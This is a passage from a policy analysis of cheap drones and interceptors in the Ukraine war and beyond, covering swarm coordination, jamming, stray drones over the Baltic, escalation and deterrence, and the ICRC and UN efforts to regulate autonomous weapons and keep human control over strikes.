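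Seven years later, interceptor drones do account for most of the long-range drones that Ukraine stops, so the question is more practical than it was in 2019. But they lack the qualities that the argument relies on. A pilot usually flies one interceptor at a time, and each interceptor destroys itself when it succeeds, so the missile formula describes them better. Airbus's Bird of Prey, which fires small missiles instead of ramming, is closer to what Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind.

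Even the missile formula overestimates the defence, because it assumes that every interceptor gets a try at an attacker. In early 2026 Ukraine was making about seven interceptors for each long-range drone that Russia launched. With seven tries at each drone and a 70% success rate per try, one or two drones would have got through in March, but about 630 did. Producing more interceptors therefore helps only if crews can get them to the right place in time.

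A border is defensible because only so many soldiers fit on one section of ground. But an attacker can keep adding drones over a single target, since 1,000 drones flying 100 metres apart fit into a square about 3 km across, and more can fly above them. If any of 50 power stations might face 30 drones, and interceptors can't move between them quickly enough, the defender needs 1,500 interceptors in place to have one for each drone, which is 50 times as many as the attacker sends. The defender needs fewer if each weapon reaches far enough to protect several sites, and jets are a problem partly because they make this harder.

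The war's record doesn't settle the question. During 2025 Russia launched more drones and a larger share of them hit. From September to December 2026 it launched more jets each week, and fewer got past. Numbers grew in both periods, but both sides' equipment also improved. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument covers only the growth in numbers.

### What coordination adds

A salvo can gain a good deal from planning alone, because people can decide before take-off where each drone goes and when it should arrive. Mutzari and colleagues consider it a limitation to model attackers as a swarm whose members react only to what they see nearby, because a well-equipped attacker could do better with a central plan.

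Drones following a plan made on the ground can't adjust to losses. Suppose 30 drones attack ten equally important targets, and each drone has a 40% chance of getting past the defences. If planners assign three drones to each target, about eight targets are hit on average, because by chance the defences stop all three drones sent to some targets while other targets are hit more than once. If the surviving drones can redivide the targets among themselves, they hit nearly ten. With fixed assignments, the attacker would need more than twice as many drones to do as well.

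Clark and colleagues found a similar benefit in a peaceful setting, a simulated seabed search by 4 to 20 underwater vehicles. When a vehicle that did not share its data was lost, the record of everything it had searched was lost too. In one illustration, this cut the area covered from 100% to 66%. Vehicles that shared their data could cover for lost neighbours and did better across the whole range of conditions. The model assumed instant sharing, but real links are slower and sometimes fail.

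Defenders also gain from coordination. In the simulation by Palmas, the better target choices came from one program directing all four guns. If two guns fire at the same drone while another drone goes unopposed, the defence wastes time, as a salvo does when it hits one target twice.

### Are the links between drones a weak point?

Jamming is the most obvious way to attack a swarm's links, but the drones have the advantage of being closer to each other than to the jammer. In the earlier jamming example, a link fails when the jamming reaches the receiver ten times as strong as the signal. A jammer 1,000 times as powerful as the drones' radios can therefore break the link between two drones 100 metres apart from up to 1 km away, or from up to 5 km away if they are 500 metres apart.

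Flying close together therefore protects a swarm from jamming but puts more drones into the beam of a microwave weapon. Jammers and microwave weapons work well as layers of one defence because a swarm that spreads out to avoid the beam becomes easier to jam.

*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes subtler dangers. When drones steer by one another's positions, a false satellite signal that misleads a few may pull others off course. A drone that an enemy has taken over might pass an identity check when it joins and send false reports later. An intruder could also move from one drone to the next.

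The same links can protect a swarm. Wang and colleagues propose that drones measure the distances between them and compare these with their reported positions. A drone whose reported position doesn't fit is probably receiving a false signal, and its neighbours can work out where it really is. A lone drone can't make this check. The paper concerns civilian and general-purpose swarms, and its evidence comes from the team's own experiments, not from combat.

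Even a successful attack on the network may achieve less than expected. If the drones store their targets before take-off, cutting their links turns the swarm back into a salvo, which would save about two of the ten targets in the example. The defender would gain much more against a swarm that depends on one leading drone, or whose members must agree before they strike. No one has publicly confirmed a true swarm attack in combat without people approving the strikes, so there is no record yet of how such a swarm behaves when its network fails.

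## Do cheap drones and cheap defences make wars harder to deter or contain?

Cheap drones let governments use force where they wouldn't risk a pilot, which should make clashes more common. But losing a drone usually angers a government less than losing a crew, so each clash may be less likely to grow. Lin-Greenberg's 2019 Columbia University dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Defences can also cause escalation, because jamming may send an armed drone somewhere neither side chose.

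### Drones that come down in the wrong country

The war in Iran raised oil prices in 2026, and Ukraine responded by attacking the Baltic ports through which Russia exports oil (1News, *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*, 2026). The drones fly close to the borders of Latvia, Estonia and Finland, and some cross them. One hit a chimney at Estonia's Auvere power station on 25 March (The Star, *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders*, 2026). In May others reached the Rezekne area of Latvia, nearly 50 km from Russia, and no one stopped them. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the incident, and the prime minister resigned three days later (Meduza, *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace*, 2026). The same month, suspected Ukrainian drones forced Lithuania's leaders into a bunker beneath parliament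 (PBS News, *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*).

Ukraine apologised for the stray drones but blamed Russian electronic warfare. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia had deliberately diverted them into Latvia. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, sees the strays as a by-product of Russian defence. Russia has too few conventional air defences for the number of drones arriving, so it relies heavily on jamming and spoofing.

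Drift alone could explain some of the incidents. The port of Ust-Luga is roughly 900 km from northern Ukraine. If Ukrainian drones drift as Russian weapons reportedly do, by around 2 km for every 100 km, one that flew the whole way without satellite signals would end up at least 18 km off course, enough to take it over a border it was meant to fly alongside. Reaching Rezekne, in Latvia, would take a larger error. A false satellite signal could cause one, but that wouldn't prove that anyone had aimed the drone at Latvia.

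A stray drone becomes more dangerous if one side decides that the country it crossed is taking part in the war. In May Russia told the UN Security Council that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia and other Baltic states, and warned that it would fire back (Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026)). Latvia's envoy called this "pure fiction". Linas Kojala, who heads a security research centre in Vilnius, saw a risk of miscalculation. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, took the threats as a sign of Russian weakness.

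Nobody has reported a Russian strike on Latvia since then. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung points out that Ukraine has launched hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia and only a few have strayed. The Baltic governments have also been willing to blame Russia for drones that Ukraine launched. When NATO fighters shot one down near the town of Balvi in August, Latvia's armed forces said Russian electronic warfare had sent it there, according to Radio Svoboda's *Винищувачі НАТО збили безпілотник над Латвією* (2026) ("NATO fighters shot down a drone over Latvia").

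This restraint has only been tested mildly so far, because the stray drones in these accounts caused political damage but no deaths. The 2 December strikes on Kyiv were more severe, killing ten people and damaging the German Embassy. Russia can blame Ukrainian jamming for where its drones landed, and Ukraine can answer that Russia launched them.

Better navigation should reduce the number of stray drones. False satellite signals don't affect image-based navigation, though it has its own weaknesses. But if jamming can't divert a drone, the country it hits will find it harder to believe a claim that the hit was an accident.

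### Whose drone was it?

On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives fell near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport, a hub for supplies to Ukraine and for NATO airlifts. It did not explode, and a police bomb squad defused it. Federal prosecutors said the drone carried professional explosive and a detonator, and that a second drone had apparently collided with a freight plane in the air (Express' *Anschlag durch „fremde Mächte“?* (2026), "Attack by 'foreign powers'?").

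Germany took four weeks to blame Russia for the drone attack at Leipzig airport. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, cited police work, the pattern of the attack and intelligence findings (Höller, 2026, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*). Germany ordered Russia to close its consulate general in Bonn, ended the leases on the Russian cultural centre in Berlin and tightened checks on Russian travellers. Vladimir Putin accused the German government of falsifying evidence, and Russia's foreign ministry promised matching measures.

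The German government withheld its concrete evidence to protect the investigation, so outsiders have to take much of its case on trust. RTL's *Drohnenanschlagsversuch auf Leipziger Flughafen* (2026) ("Attempted drone attack on Leipzig airport") reported eleven days later that secret files pointed to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) described two suspects, one reportedly linked to the GRU.

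Slow and doubtful attribution probably makes a single incident less likely to escalate. Four weeks give people time to calm down, and a government that can't publish its proof will struggle to justify a military response. But this also reduces the consequences for whoever ordered the attack. Losing a consulate is a small loss for Russia compared with what it would have gained from destroying a transport plane, so the doubt that contained this incident could encourage another.

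Tracing a weapon to its owner doesn't show whether the owner meant it to land where it did. On 20 November three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, and Polish prosecutors traced them to a plant in Dubna. Poland's prime minister called the incident a likely provocation, timed to coincide with European military exercises in the country (PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026)). It could also have been an accident, because Ukrainian spoofing misleads some cruise missiles and several flying together could follow the same false signal. No published evidence establishes whether it was deliberate.

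Shooting a drone down helps with attribution because investigators can examine the wreckage, but drones can be hard to shoot down. On 11 November at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). NATO jets fired at one over Lithuania and missed twice, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). On 27 November Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which flew back to its launch site. The military didn't say whose drone it had been chasing (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

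### Exchanges too fast for people to stop

Suppose two hostile countries both let software choose and attack targets along their border. One side's drone detects a radar and attacks it. The other side's software classifies this as the start of an offensive and launches drones at the places the attack seems to have come from. The first side's software then responds in the same way. If each round takes two minutes, ten rounds take 20 minutes. By comparison, Germany took four weeks to decide who had attacked Leipzig, and NATO's diplomats held emergency talks on the missiles in Poland days after they landed.

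Human decisions have already prevented some shots, but faster drones leave less time for such decisions. Late on 23 November a Russian drone entered Polish airspace (ABC News, *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says*, 2026). *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Poland's military authorised its crews to shoot it down, then held fire as it turned east. Over Estonia on 1 September, Turkish air force fighters also held their fire while a drone heading for Narva turned back towards Russia by itself (Myronyshena, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, 2026).

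The runaway exchange is still hypothetical. It requires both countries to let software strike back at launch sites, a much larger step than letting it shoot at incoming drones. An interceptor that fires too readily over home territory destroys a drone and may damage whatever is underneath. The exchange would also stop when the launchers were empty, because people decide how many drones are ready to fly.

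We can't learn much about this danger from the war in Ukraine, where both sides already attack each other every day. A crisis between countries at peace would be riskier, because the first few exchanges of fire could decide whether a war began. Autonomous interceptors might help in such a crisis, since a government that trusts them to stop a drone has less reason to attack the launch site.

### When only a machine is lost

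In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone near Syria. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels, sent warships and imposed sanctions. Lin-Greenberg opens with these two cases, then uses experiments to test whether the responses differed because the drone had no pilot.

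In one experiment, 78 mid-ranking American officers read that a rival had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft was either a drone or a U-2 spy plane whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. Each officer then chose a response, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site.

| What the rival shot down | Officers | Chose a show of force or an airstrike | Chose an airstrike |
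|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 19 | 37% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 19 | 53% | 32% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 19 | 68% | 26% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 21 | 81% | 57% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is large, and Lin-Greenberg finds it unlikely to be due to chance. The middle rows are weaker evidence. Lin-Greenberg interprets them as showing that officers treat drones as a different kind of thing even when no pilot dies, but the difference between the drone and the rescued pilot is three officers out of 19. On airstrikes alone, the three groups in which nobody died differ by one or two officers. Most of the extra anger seems to come from the pilot's death.

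Lin-Greenberg also ran wargames with seven teams made up mostly of military personnel. Four teams lost a drone and none struck back, though one agreed to destroy the missile site before settling for a show of force because it feared escalation. The other three lost a crewed aircraft with four people aboard. All three approved airstrikes, and two also sent troops across the border to recover the remains.

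#### Shooting more readily at drones

In a further experiment on the opposite situation, officers read that an armed enemy aircraft was approaching a coalition base and ignoring radio calls. When the aircraft was a drone, 51% thought shooting it down was appropriate, compared with 10% when it had a pilot. In a separate sample of 303 American adults, the figures were 36% and 9%.

NATO's behaviour fits this. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes that NATO members usually try to shoot down Russian drones, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, the jets that met them didn't try to shoot them down. Spanish F-18s now shoot down Russian drones over Romania, according to Voxeurop's *An alert every two days*.

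These two findings work against each other, but by a rough calculation an intruding drone is more likely than a crewed aircraft to lead to a military response. The chance that the defender shoots down the intruder and the sender then favours a military response is about 19% for a drone (51% × 37%) and about 8% for a crewed aircraft (10% × 81%).

The calculation assumes that a rival would react as American officers do. It also combines scenarios that don't quite match. The officers were responding to the loss of an unarmed aircraft in international airspace, which is a greater provocation than losing an intruder over someone else's base, so both percentages are probably too high. The responses also aren't equally serious, since officers were much more willing to choose airstrikes after a pilot's death. The result is still a reason for caution about the claim that drones contain crises, even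 before counting the extra missions governments will fly.

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), a book that extends the research, Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones encourage leaders to use force but argues that the resulting operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts. MIT News quotes the accompanying warning of a "moral hazard", in which leaders who think of drones as cheap may get into more confrontations. Leipzig is a plausible example, since it's hard to imagine Russia sending a crewed bomber there.

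The research mostly concerns what happens after a government loses a drone. The cheap drones in this war are weapons that destroy themselves, so whom they kill matters more. The United States answered the deadly drone attack on Tower 22 in January 2024 with airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Whether the weapon had a pilot probably has little effect on how a government reacts to such a strike. MIT News reports that Lin-Greenberg also leaves open what changes when drones become more autonomous.

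### Denial and punishment

A government deters an attack by convincing the attacker that the attack would probably fail (denial) or that the harm done in retaliation would outweigh any gain (punishment). Nets, guns and interceptor drones are tools of denial, while long-range drones are mostly tools of punishment.

Denial by cheap defences works through the attacker's costs:

cost per hit = price of one drone ÷ (share that get through × chance that one of those hits)

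Suppose a drone costs $35,000 and half of those that get through hit their target. If the defence stops 90% of drones, each hit costs the attacker $700,000 on average. If it stops 75%, each hit costs $280,000. Both are small compared with the $10 million loss of a transformer. For a hit to cost the attacker as much as the damage it does, the defence would have to stop about 99.3% of drones, well above Ukraine's overall rate.

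Russia's behaviour suggests it considers the price acceptable. The 6,473 drones it launched in October would have cost about $227 million at $35,000 each, and the real total was higher because jet-powered drones cost more. Ukraine's defences got better at stopping jet-powered drones between September and early December, yet Russia's weekly launches of them rose by about 50%.

Denial came closest to working in late spring, when Russia's launches fell noticeably before the jets arrived. Israel said that none of Iran's drones got through in April 2024, and when Iran attacked again that October, it used ballistic missiles. In both cases the defence made one weapon unattractive and the attacker switched to another, usually a more expensive one. This helps the defender, but it doesn't deter the attack.

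#### Punishing with cheap drones

Cheap drones could make threats of punishment easier to believe. A leader who threatens to send pilots may lose the will to continue once some of them die. Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist, has argued that because drones cost little and risk few lives, it is politically possible to "keep shooting forever".

Ukraine has come close to doing this. It has sent more than a thousand drones into Russia on some nights, by Russia's count, and has kept attacking the oil trade that pays for the war. Russia's raids haven't shrunk, though we can't know how large they would have been without the Ukrainian campaign. The campaign may also reduce Russia's income over several years. But a threat deters only if the other side can avoid the harm by holding back. Ukraine wants to damage Russia's war economy for as long as the war lasts, so Russia has little to gain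 by sparing one Ukrainian city.

Punishment also creates much of the risk in the Baltic. The drones that strayed into Estonia and Latvia were sent by Ukraine to punish Russia, and more will stray if Ukraine sends more.

In the Gulf, threats of punishment failed on both sides in 2026. Iran's Shaheds were well known, yet they didn't deter the United States and Israel from attacking. American power didn't stop Iran from sending Shaheds across the Gulf, and some hit. We can learn less from this war about deterrence by denial, because the interceptor drones arrived after it began and so couldn't have discouraged anyone from starting it.

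### Surprise strikes on parked aircraft

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 avoided most of the usual defences because lorries carried its drones past the border radars and belts of jammers. Even at $2,000 apiece, its 117 FPV drones would together have cost less than a tenth as much as one Patriot missile.

The fear is that this gives each side a reason to strike first. If two countries have 50 bombers each and a surprise attack would destroy 20, whichever strikes first would have 50 bombers against 30. In a crisis, both would therefore worry about waiting. The danger is greater when the bombers can also carry nuclear weapons, as Russia's can, because a government might mistake a raid on them for the start of a nuclear attack.

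Russia did not react that way to Spiderweb. It kept up its conventional raids on Ukraine and used no nuclear weapons. But the two countries had been at war for more than three years, so Russia had little reason to read the raid as the start of something new. The same attack in peacetime, between countries with already tense relations, would be more ambiguous.

Cheap defences may deter a surprise attack on bombers by smuggled drones better than they deter nightly bombardment. If each side has 50 bombers and shelters cut the loss from 20 to two, striking first leaves the attacker with 50 against 48, which is little reason to start a war. A country has few bomber airfields, so it can afford to protect them all. The attacker also can't easily make up for failed drones by sending more, because smuggling more raises the chance of discovery, and after the first raid the other side will be searching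 lorries.

### Taiwan

Like Spiderweb, an invasion of Taiwan would need to succeed quickly. China would have to bring troops across a strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest, in ships that are expensive and slow to replace. Drones could stop the landing by sinking enough of those ships, so Taiwan and the United States have reason to hope that cheap weapons will deter China by denial.

Those weapons cost more when they need longer range. In a war over Taiwan, fibre-optic FPV drones could reach landing craft near the beaches but not ships leaving Chinese ports. A report by CNAS (2024) warns that drones with enough endurance for such a war will inevitably cost more than those used in Ukraine. It concludes that drones alone wouldn't win a war to defend Taiwan, and that China's large fleet could give it an edge unless the United States and Taiwan quickly close the gap and build layered defences.

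China could also use drones to bombard the island for months without landing. The costs would then be closer to those in Ukraine, and interceptors would make each hit more expensive without making the campaign pointless. Taiwan would also have more trouble than Ukraine replacing what it used, because Ukraine receives parts and weapons by land from its neighbours, while an island under attack would depend on ships, aircraft or stocks built up beforehand. The CNAS exercise described earlier found the same kind of shortage at dispersed American bases.

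Cheap defences could plausibly help Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion, but they offer much less against a long bombardment meant to force a surrender. Nobody can test either judgement without a war.

### Do drones favour the attacker?

Many writers have argued that drones help attackers in general. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) breaks this argument into three claims: that small drones favour attack because they slip past radars, that low prices let weak armies catch up with strong ones, and that precise strikes from a distance make close combat unnecessary.

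Calcara and colleagues reject all three. They argue that since at least the 1960s, aircraft have survived by hiding from air defences while defenders have tried to find them, and that the same is true of drones. A drone that the defender finds is vulnerable to jamming and missiles. Flying drones well takes skilled people and expensive supporting equipment, so drones don't let poor armies catch up. Soldiers on the ground can hide too. They test the argument on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which other analysts had cited as proof of a drone revolution.

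The drones in those wars weighed more than 600 kg, flew at medium altitude and were meant to return. An FPV drone or a Shahed only has to reach its target. If an attacker launches 1,000 cheap drones, the defender has to find nearly all of them, because the 100 it misses can do a lot of damage. This weakens the first of the three rejections. The second is much less convincing now at short range, where a $350 drone can destroy a vehicle worth thousands of times as much, though Russia's jets and mesh networks show how quickly the supporting equipment becomes complicated again.

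The idea of a continuing contest has held up better. A February report by CNAS (2024) found that drones hadn't given either side in Ukraine a decisive edge, because each quickly copied the other's innovations. An August article in War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, still described an evolving contest between hiding and finding, with no decisive strategic advantage for Ukraine. The race between interceptors and jet drones fits this description.

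On the ground, cheap drones often help the defender, because troops have to leave cover to advance. Salinas and LeVay (2026) accept that drones are lethal and shape movement across the battlefield, but the title of their paper, *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, suggests that armies may also be manoeuvring badly. Drones can also help an attacker, as in the Kursk region, where Russia used them to cut Ukraine's supply roads.

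The evidence suggests that cheap drones have made it harder to seize a country, which helps somewhat to deter invasion. They have also made it easier to hurt a country, so long bombardments have become somewhat harder to deter.

### What unreliable jamming does to confidence

Deterrence by denial requires the attacker to believe the defence will work. Jammers are poorly suited to creating that belief because their owners keep their performance secret, and an update to the attacker's software can make them useless overnight. Shelters are more convincing because attackers can see them in satellite images and can't weaken them by updating a drone's software.

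Autonomy makes the attacker uncertain too. In the earlier example of a layered defence, an average of 4.5 of 100 drones got through if they depended on radio and satellite signals, and 18 if they steered by camera. An attacker who thinks there is an even chance that the cameras will work should expect about 11 to get through. But neither Russia nor Ukraine has published test results for such systems, and fog or an old map could cause them to fail during an attack.

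This uncertainty matters most to an attacker planning a single decisive strike, who may call it off. It hardly matters to one who attacks every night and can use what each raid reveals to improve the next. Unreliable autonomy may therefore discourage surprise attacks for a while without discouraging a war of attrition. As the software improves and is proven in combat, it will discourage surprise attacks less.

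The defender has the opposite problem, since it has to plan for jamming to fail. It can buy more interceptors or try to destroy drones before they reach its territory. After the missiles fell in Poland, the foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, told allies that they should "anticipate how to neutralize threats, not just wait for them". Ukraine has asked its European backers to help shoot down Russian drones and missiles over Ukrainian territory. On 2 December NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said there was "no consensus" among the 32 members for doing that, according to ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026). If they agreed, allied pilots would be firing at Russian weapons in a war that NATO has so far stayed out of.

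## Can people stay in control of drones that jamming has cut off?

People need a communications link to supervise a drone, correct its choice of target or call it back, and jammers disrupt that link. Jamming can stop drones that need a human operator, but it does little against drones that choose their own targets. Better jamming therefore makes self-targeting drones more attractive, at a time when most governments in the UN talks want binding limits on them.

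### Does jamming really remove the person?

Russia and Ukraine have mostly responded to jamming by protecting the link between drone and operator. Ukraine's National Guard now flies most of its FPV drones on fibre-optic cable, and mesh networks let Russian operators steer attack drones from 150 to 175 km away. Both methods let a person watch the target almost until impact.

Keeping a person in control costs money, though. At this autumn's prices, 20 km of cable costs about $900 and a mesh modem at least $2,000. The small computers that investigators found in Russia's self-guided Molniya drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Pilots also have to work within reach of units like Rubicon, which hunt drone crews. An army that is short of money or pilots may drop the link even where it could keep it.

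The clearest public case of jamming leading an attacker to stop using remote pilots is in Kyiv. According to Beskrestnov, Russia switched to drones that steer themselves by camera within weeks of Ukraine setting up a dome of jammers to block radio control. A Russian planner may still have chosen every target before launch.

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so choosing the target matters more than steering in the legal debate. A drone isn't autonomous in this sense just because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that somebody has already picked. The treaty proposals are therefore not aimed at a drone that loses its link and carries on to the truck its pilot marked. The dilemma is hardest with moving targets that nobody can see at launch, such as a convoy 100 km behind the front.

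### What the Red Cross proposes

The most detailed proposals come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral body that works to uphold the laws of war. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) starts from commanders' existing duties. Before an attack, they must judge whether the target is military, whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive, and what precautions would reduce it. People who launch an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, or where and when, so the ICRC concludes that they must make these judgements in advance for every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and time in which it is active. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

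The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of weapon outright:

- weapons whose behaviour and effects the user can't understand, predict and explain
- weapons that target people.

The ban on targeting people exists because a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as a soldier raising one to fire.

Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The user would have to limit how long they operate, the area they cover and the number of attacks they make. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC (2026) stresses that it isn't trying to ban all autonomous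 weapons.

The proposal calls for supervision only "as far as feasible", and jamming may make it infeasible, so a drone isn't grounded just because it has lost its link. But the ICRC also argues that the law on precautions may oblige a commander to choose a different weapon if it would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm. A commander might therefore struggle to justify sending a drone that nobody can stop when a fibre-optic one could do the same job.

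The ICRC is more doubtful about swarms. A complex swarm's behaviour can emerge from many small interactions, so a commander can know only how probable different results are. The ICRC thinks such swarms would probably be unlawful under existing law if they rely on machine learning. A swarm that follows simple, fixed rules is more likely to be lawful.

### The UN talks and their result

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that also restricts mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The General Assembly then passed a resolution on the subject with 152 votes in favour, according to *Advocating for a legally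 binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*. Such resolutions express governments' opinions but aren't legally binding.

A group of government experts did the detailed work. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has much in common with the ICRC's list. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks, and keep each weapon within a defined perimeter. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone with a self-destruct timer could satisfy this measure without a communications link.

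By August, negotiators had removed one of the ICRC's main safeguards from the draft, the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects to this change and to the lack of a ban on targeting people. The ICRC still called the text a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use.

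Despite agreement on a text, the convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Delegates instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

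Support for a treaty is broad, but the number of supporters depends on what is counted. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots titled its November count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one.

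If 65 or more of the parties agree, they can get around the consensus rule by convening a negotiating conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By Human Rights Watch's count, there are already enough votes. But a treaty made that way would probably lack Russia and the United States, at least at first. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines was also made without the main military powers. The ICRC credits it with a vast fall in mine casualties, but also notes that those powers' reluctance to give up mines has kept the weapons from disappearing.

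### American, Ukrainian and Russian practice

The January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person must approve each strike. An autonomous weapon had to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it couldn't, it had to stop or get further instructions from its operator, so a weapon cut off by jamming had to stop. Senior officials also had to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

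The directive's original 2012 version dealt with jamming more directly. If an uncrewed, semi-autonomous weapon lost communications, it could still attack targets a person had already selected but could not select new ones.

Ukraine's rule appears to be stricter, since Brave1 says that a person always authorises a Hornet's strike. Tests of self-targeting drones in Crimea suggest that the rule may be loosening. Russia seems to have published no comparable requirement. Evidence from the Zaporizhzhia attack suggests that Russia lets software pick the final target within a place that a person has chosen.

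The table shows what each rule would allow once jamming has cut the link.

| Rule or practice | Must a person approve each strike? | After the link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal | No | The weapon may continue within strict limits, if it can disable itself |
| UN draft, December 2025 | No | Much the same, with looser limits on targets |
| US directive, 2023 | No | The weapon may finish within its set time and area, or must stop |
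| Ukraine's stated practice | Yes | The drone may finish only on a target that a person chose |

### Approving strikes and vetoing them

If a person has to approve every strike, drones that lose contact don't have permission to attack. But if drones are allowed to strike unless a person vetoes it, a jammer can cut off the supervisor without stopping the attack.

Supervision can fail even when the link works. Suppose 20 drones each propose a target within the same minute, and the software is right nine times in ten. One person who needs 10 seconds to judge each target can review only six of them. This person approves every correct target and catches four out of five wrong ones.

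| Arrangement | Link working: correct strikes | Link working: wrong strikes | Link jammed: correct strikes | Link jammed: wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves each strike | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person can veto | 18 | 1.5 | 18 | 2 |
| Nobody supervises | 18 | 2 | 18 | 2 |

Requiring human approval prevents nearly all the errors but loses 70% of the useful strikes. A human veto keeps all the useful strikes but prevents only a quarter of the errors, and none when jamming cuts the link. Four people could judge all 20 targets, but the army would then replace fewer pilots than it hoped.

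The results are much worse when the software searches a crowded area. In the earlier example of a city district, about 85% of detections were wrong, so 17 of the 20 strikes would be errors, and the veto would still let about 13 of them through. A sensible supervisor would call off the whole swarm after the first few mistakes, so a single order that stops every drone may be more useful than 20 separate vetoes.

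An order to stop can also get through heavier jamming than live video can, because it is short enough to send slowly. A radio message sent 100 times more slowly tolerates about 100 times more interference, which cuts a jammer's reach to a tenth. A supervisor may therefore still be able to stop a swarm after losing the video, but will have to decide without seeing what it is about to hit.

A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described how supervisors can trust the machine too much or lose track of what it is doing. It recommended combining supervision with limits on the weapon and on where it operates. The problem was evident in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as a missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's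 crew had about a minute to decide, whereas a Geran-4 covers its last kilometre in seven seconds.

#### One operator, many drones

One person can direct a large group of drones by choosing a set of targets once instead of approving each strike. A 2020 study of swarms by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treated steering each drone individually as impractical and looked at control of the group as a whole. If an operator marks a column of ten trucks, the drones can divide the trucks among themselves without further approval, and redivide them if some drones are lost.

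The chair of the UN expert group drew a similar line on the group's last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair said a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the chair said, the weapon still counts as autonomous. It would seem, then, that a swarm sent to find any military truck on the road would meet the definition, but one sent against those ten trucks would not.

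This only helps if somebody can see the column when the attack begins. If jamming cuts the link before the drones arrive, the operator has to choose using older information, and the trucks will have moved.

### Setting the limits before launch

Before launch, a commander decides how many drones may search, where, for how long and for what. The drones carry those limits with them, so this control doesn't need a link.

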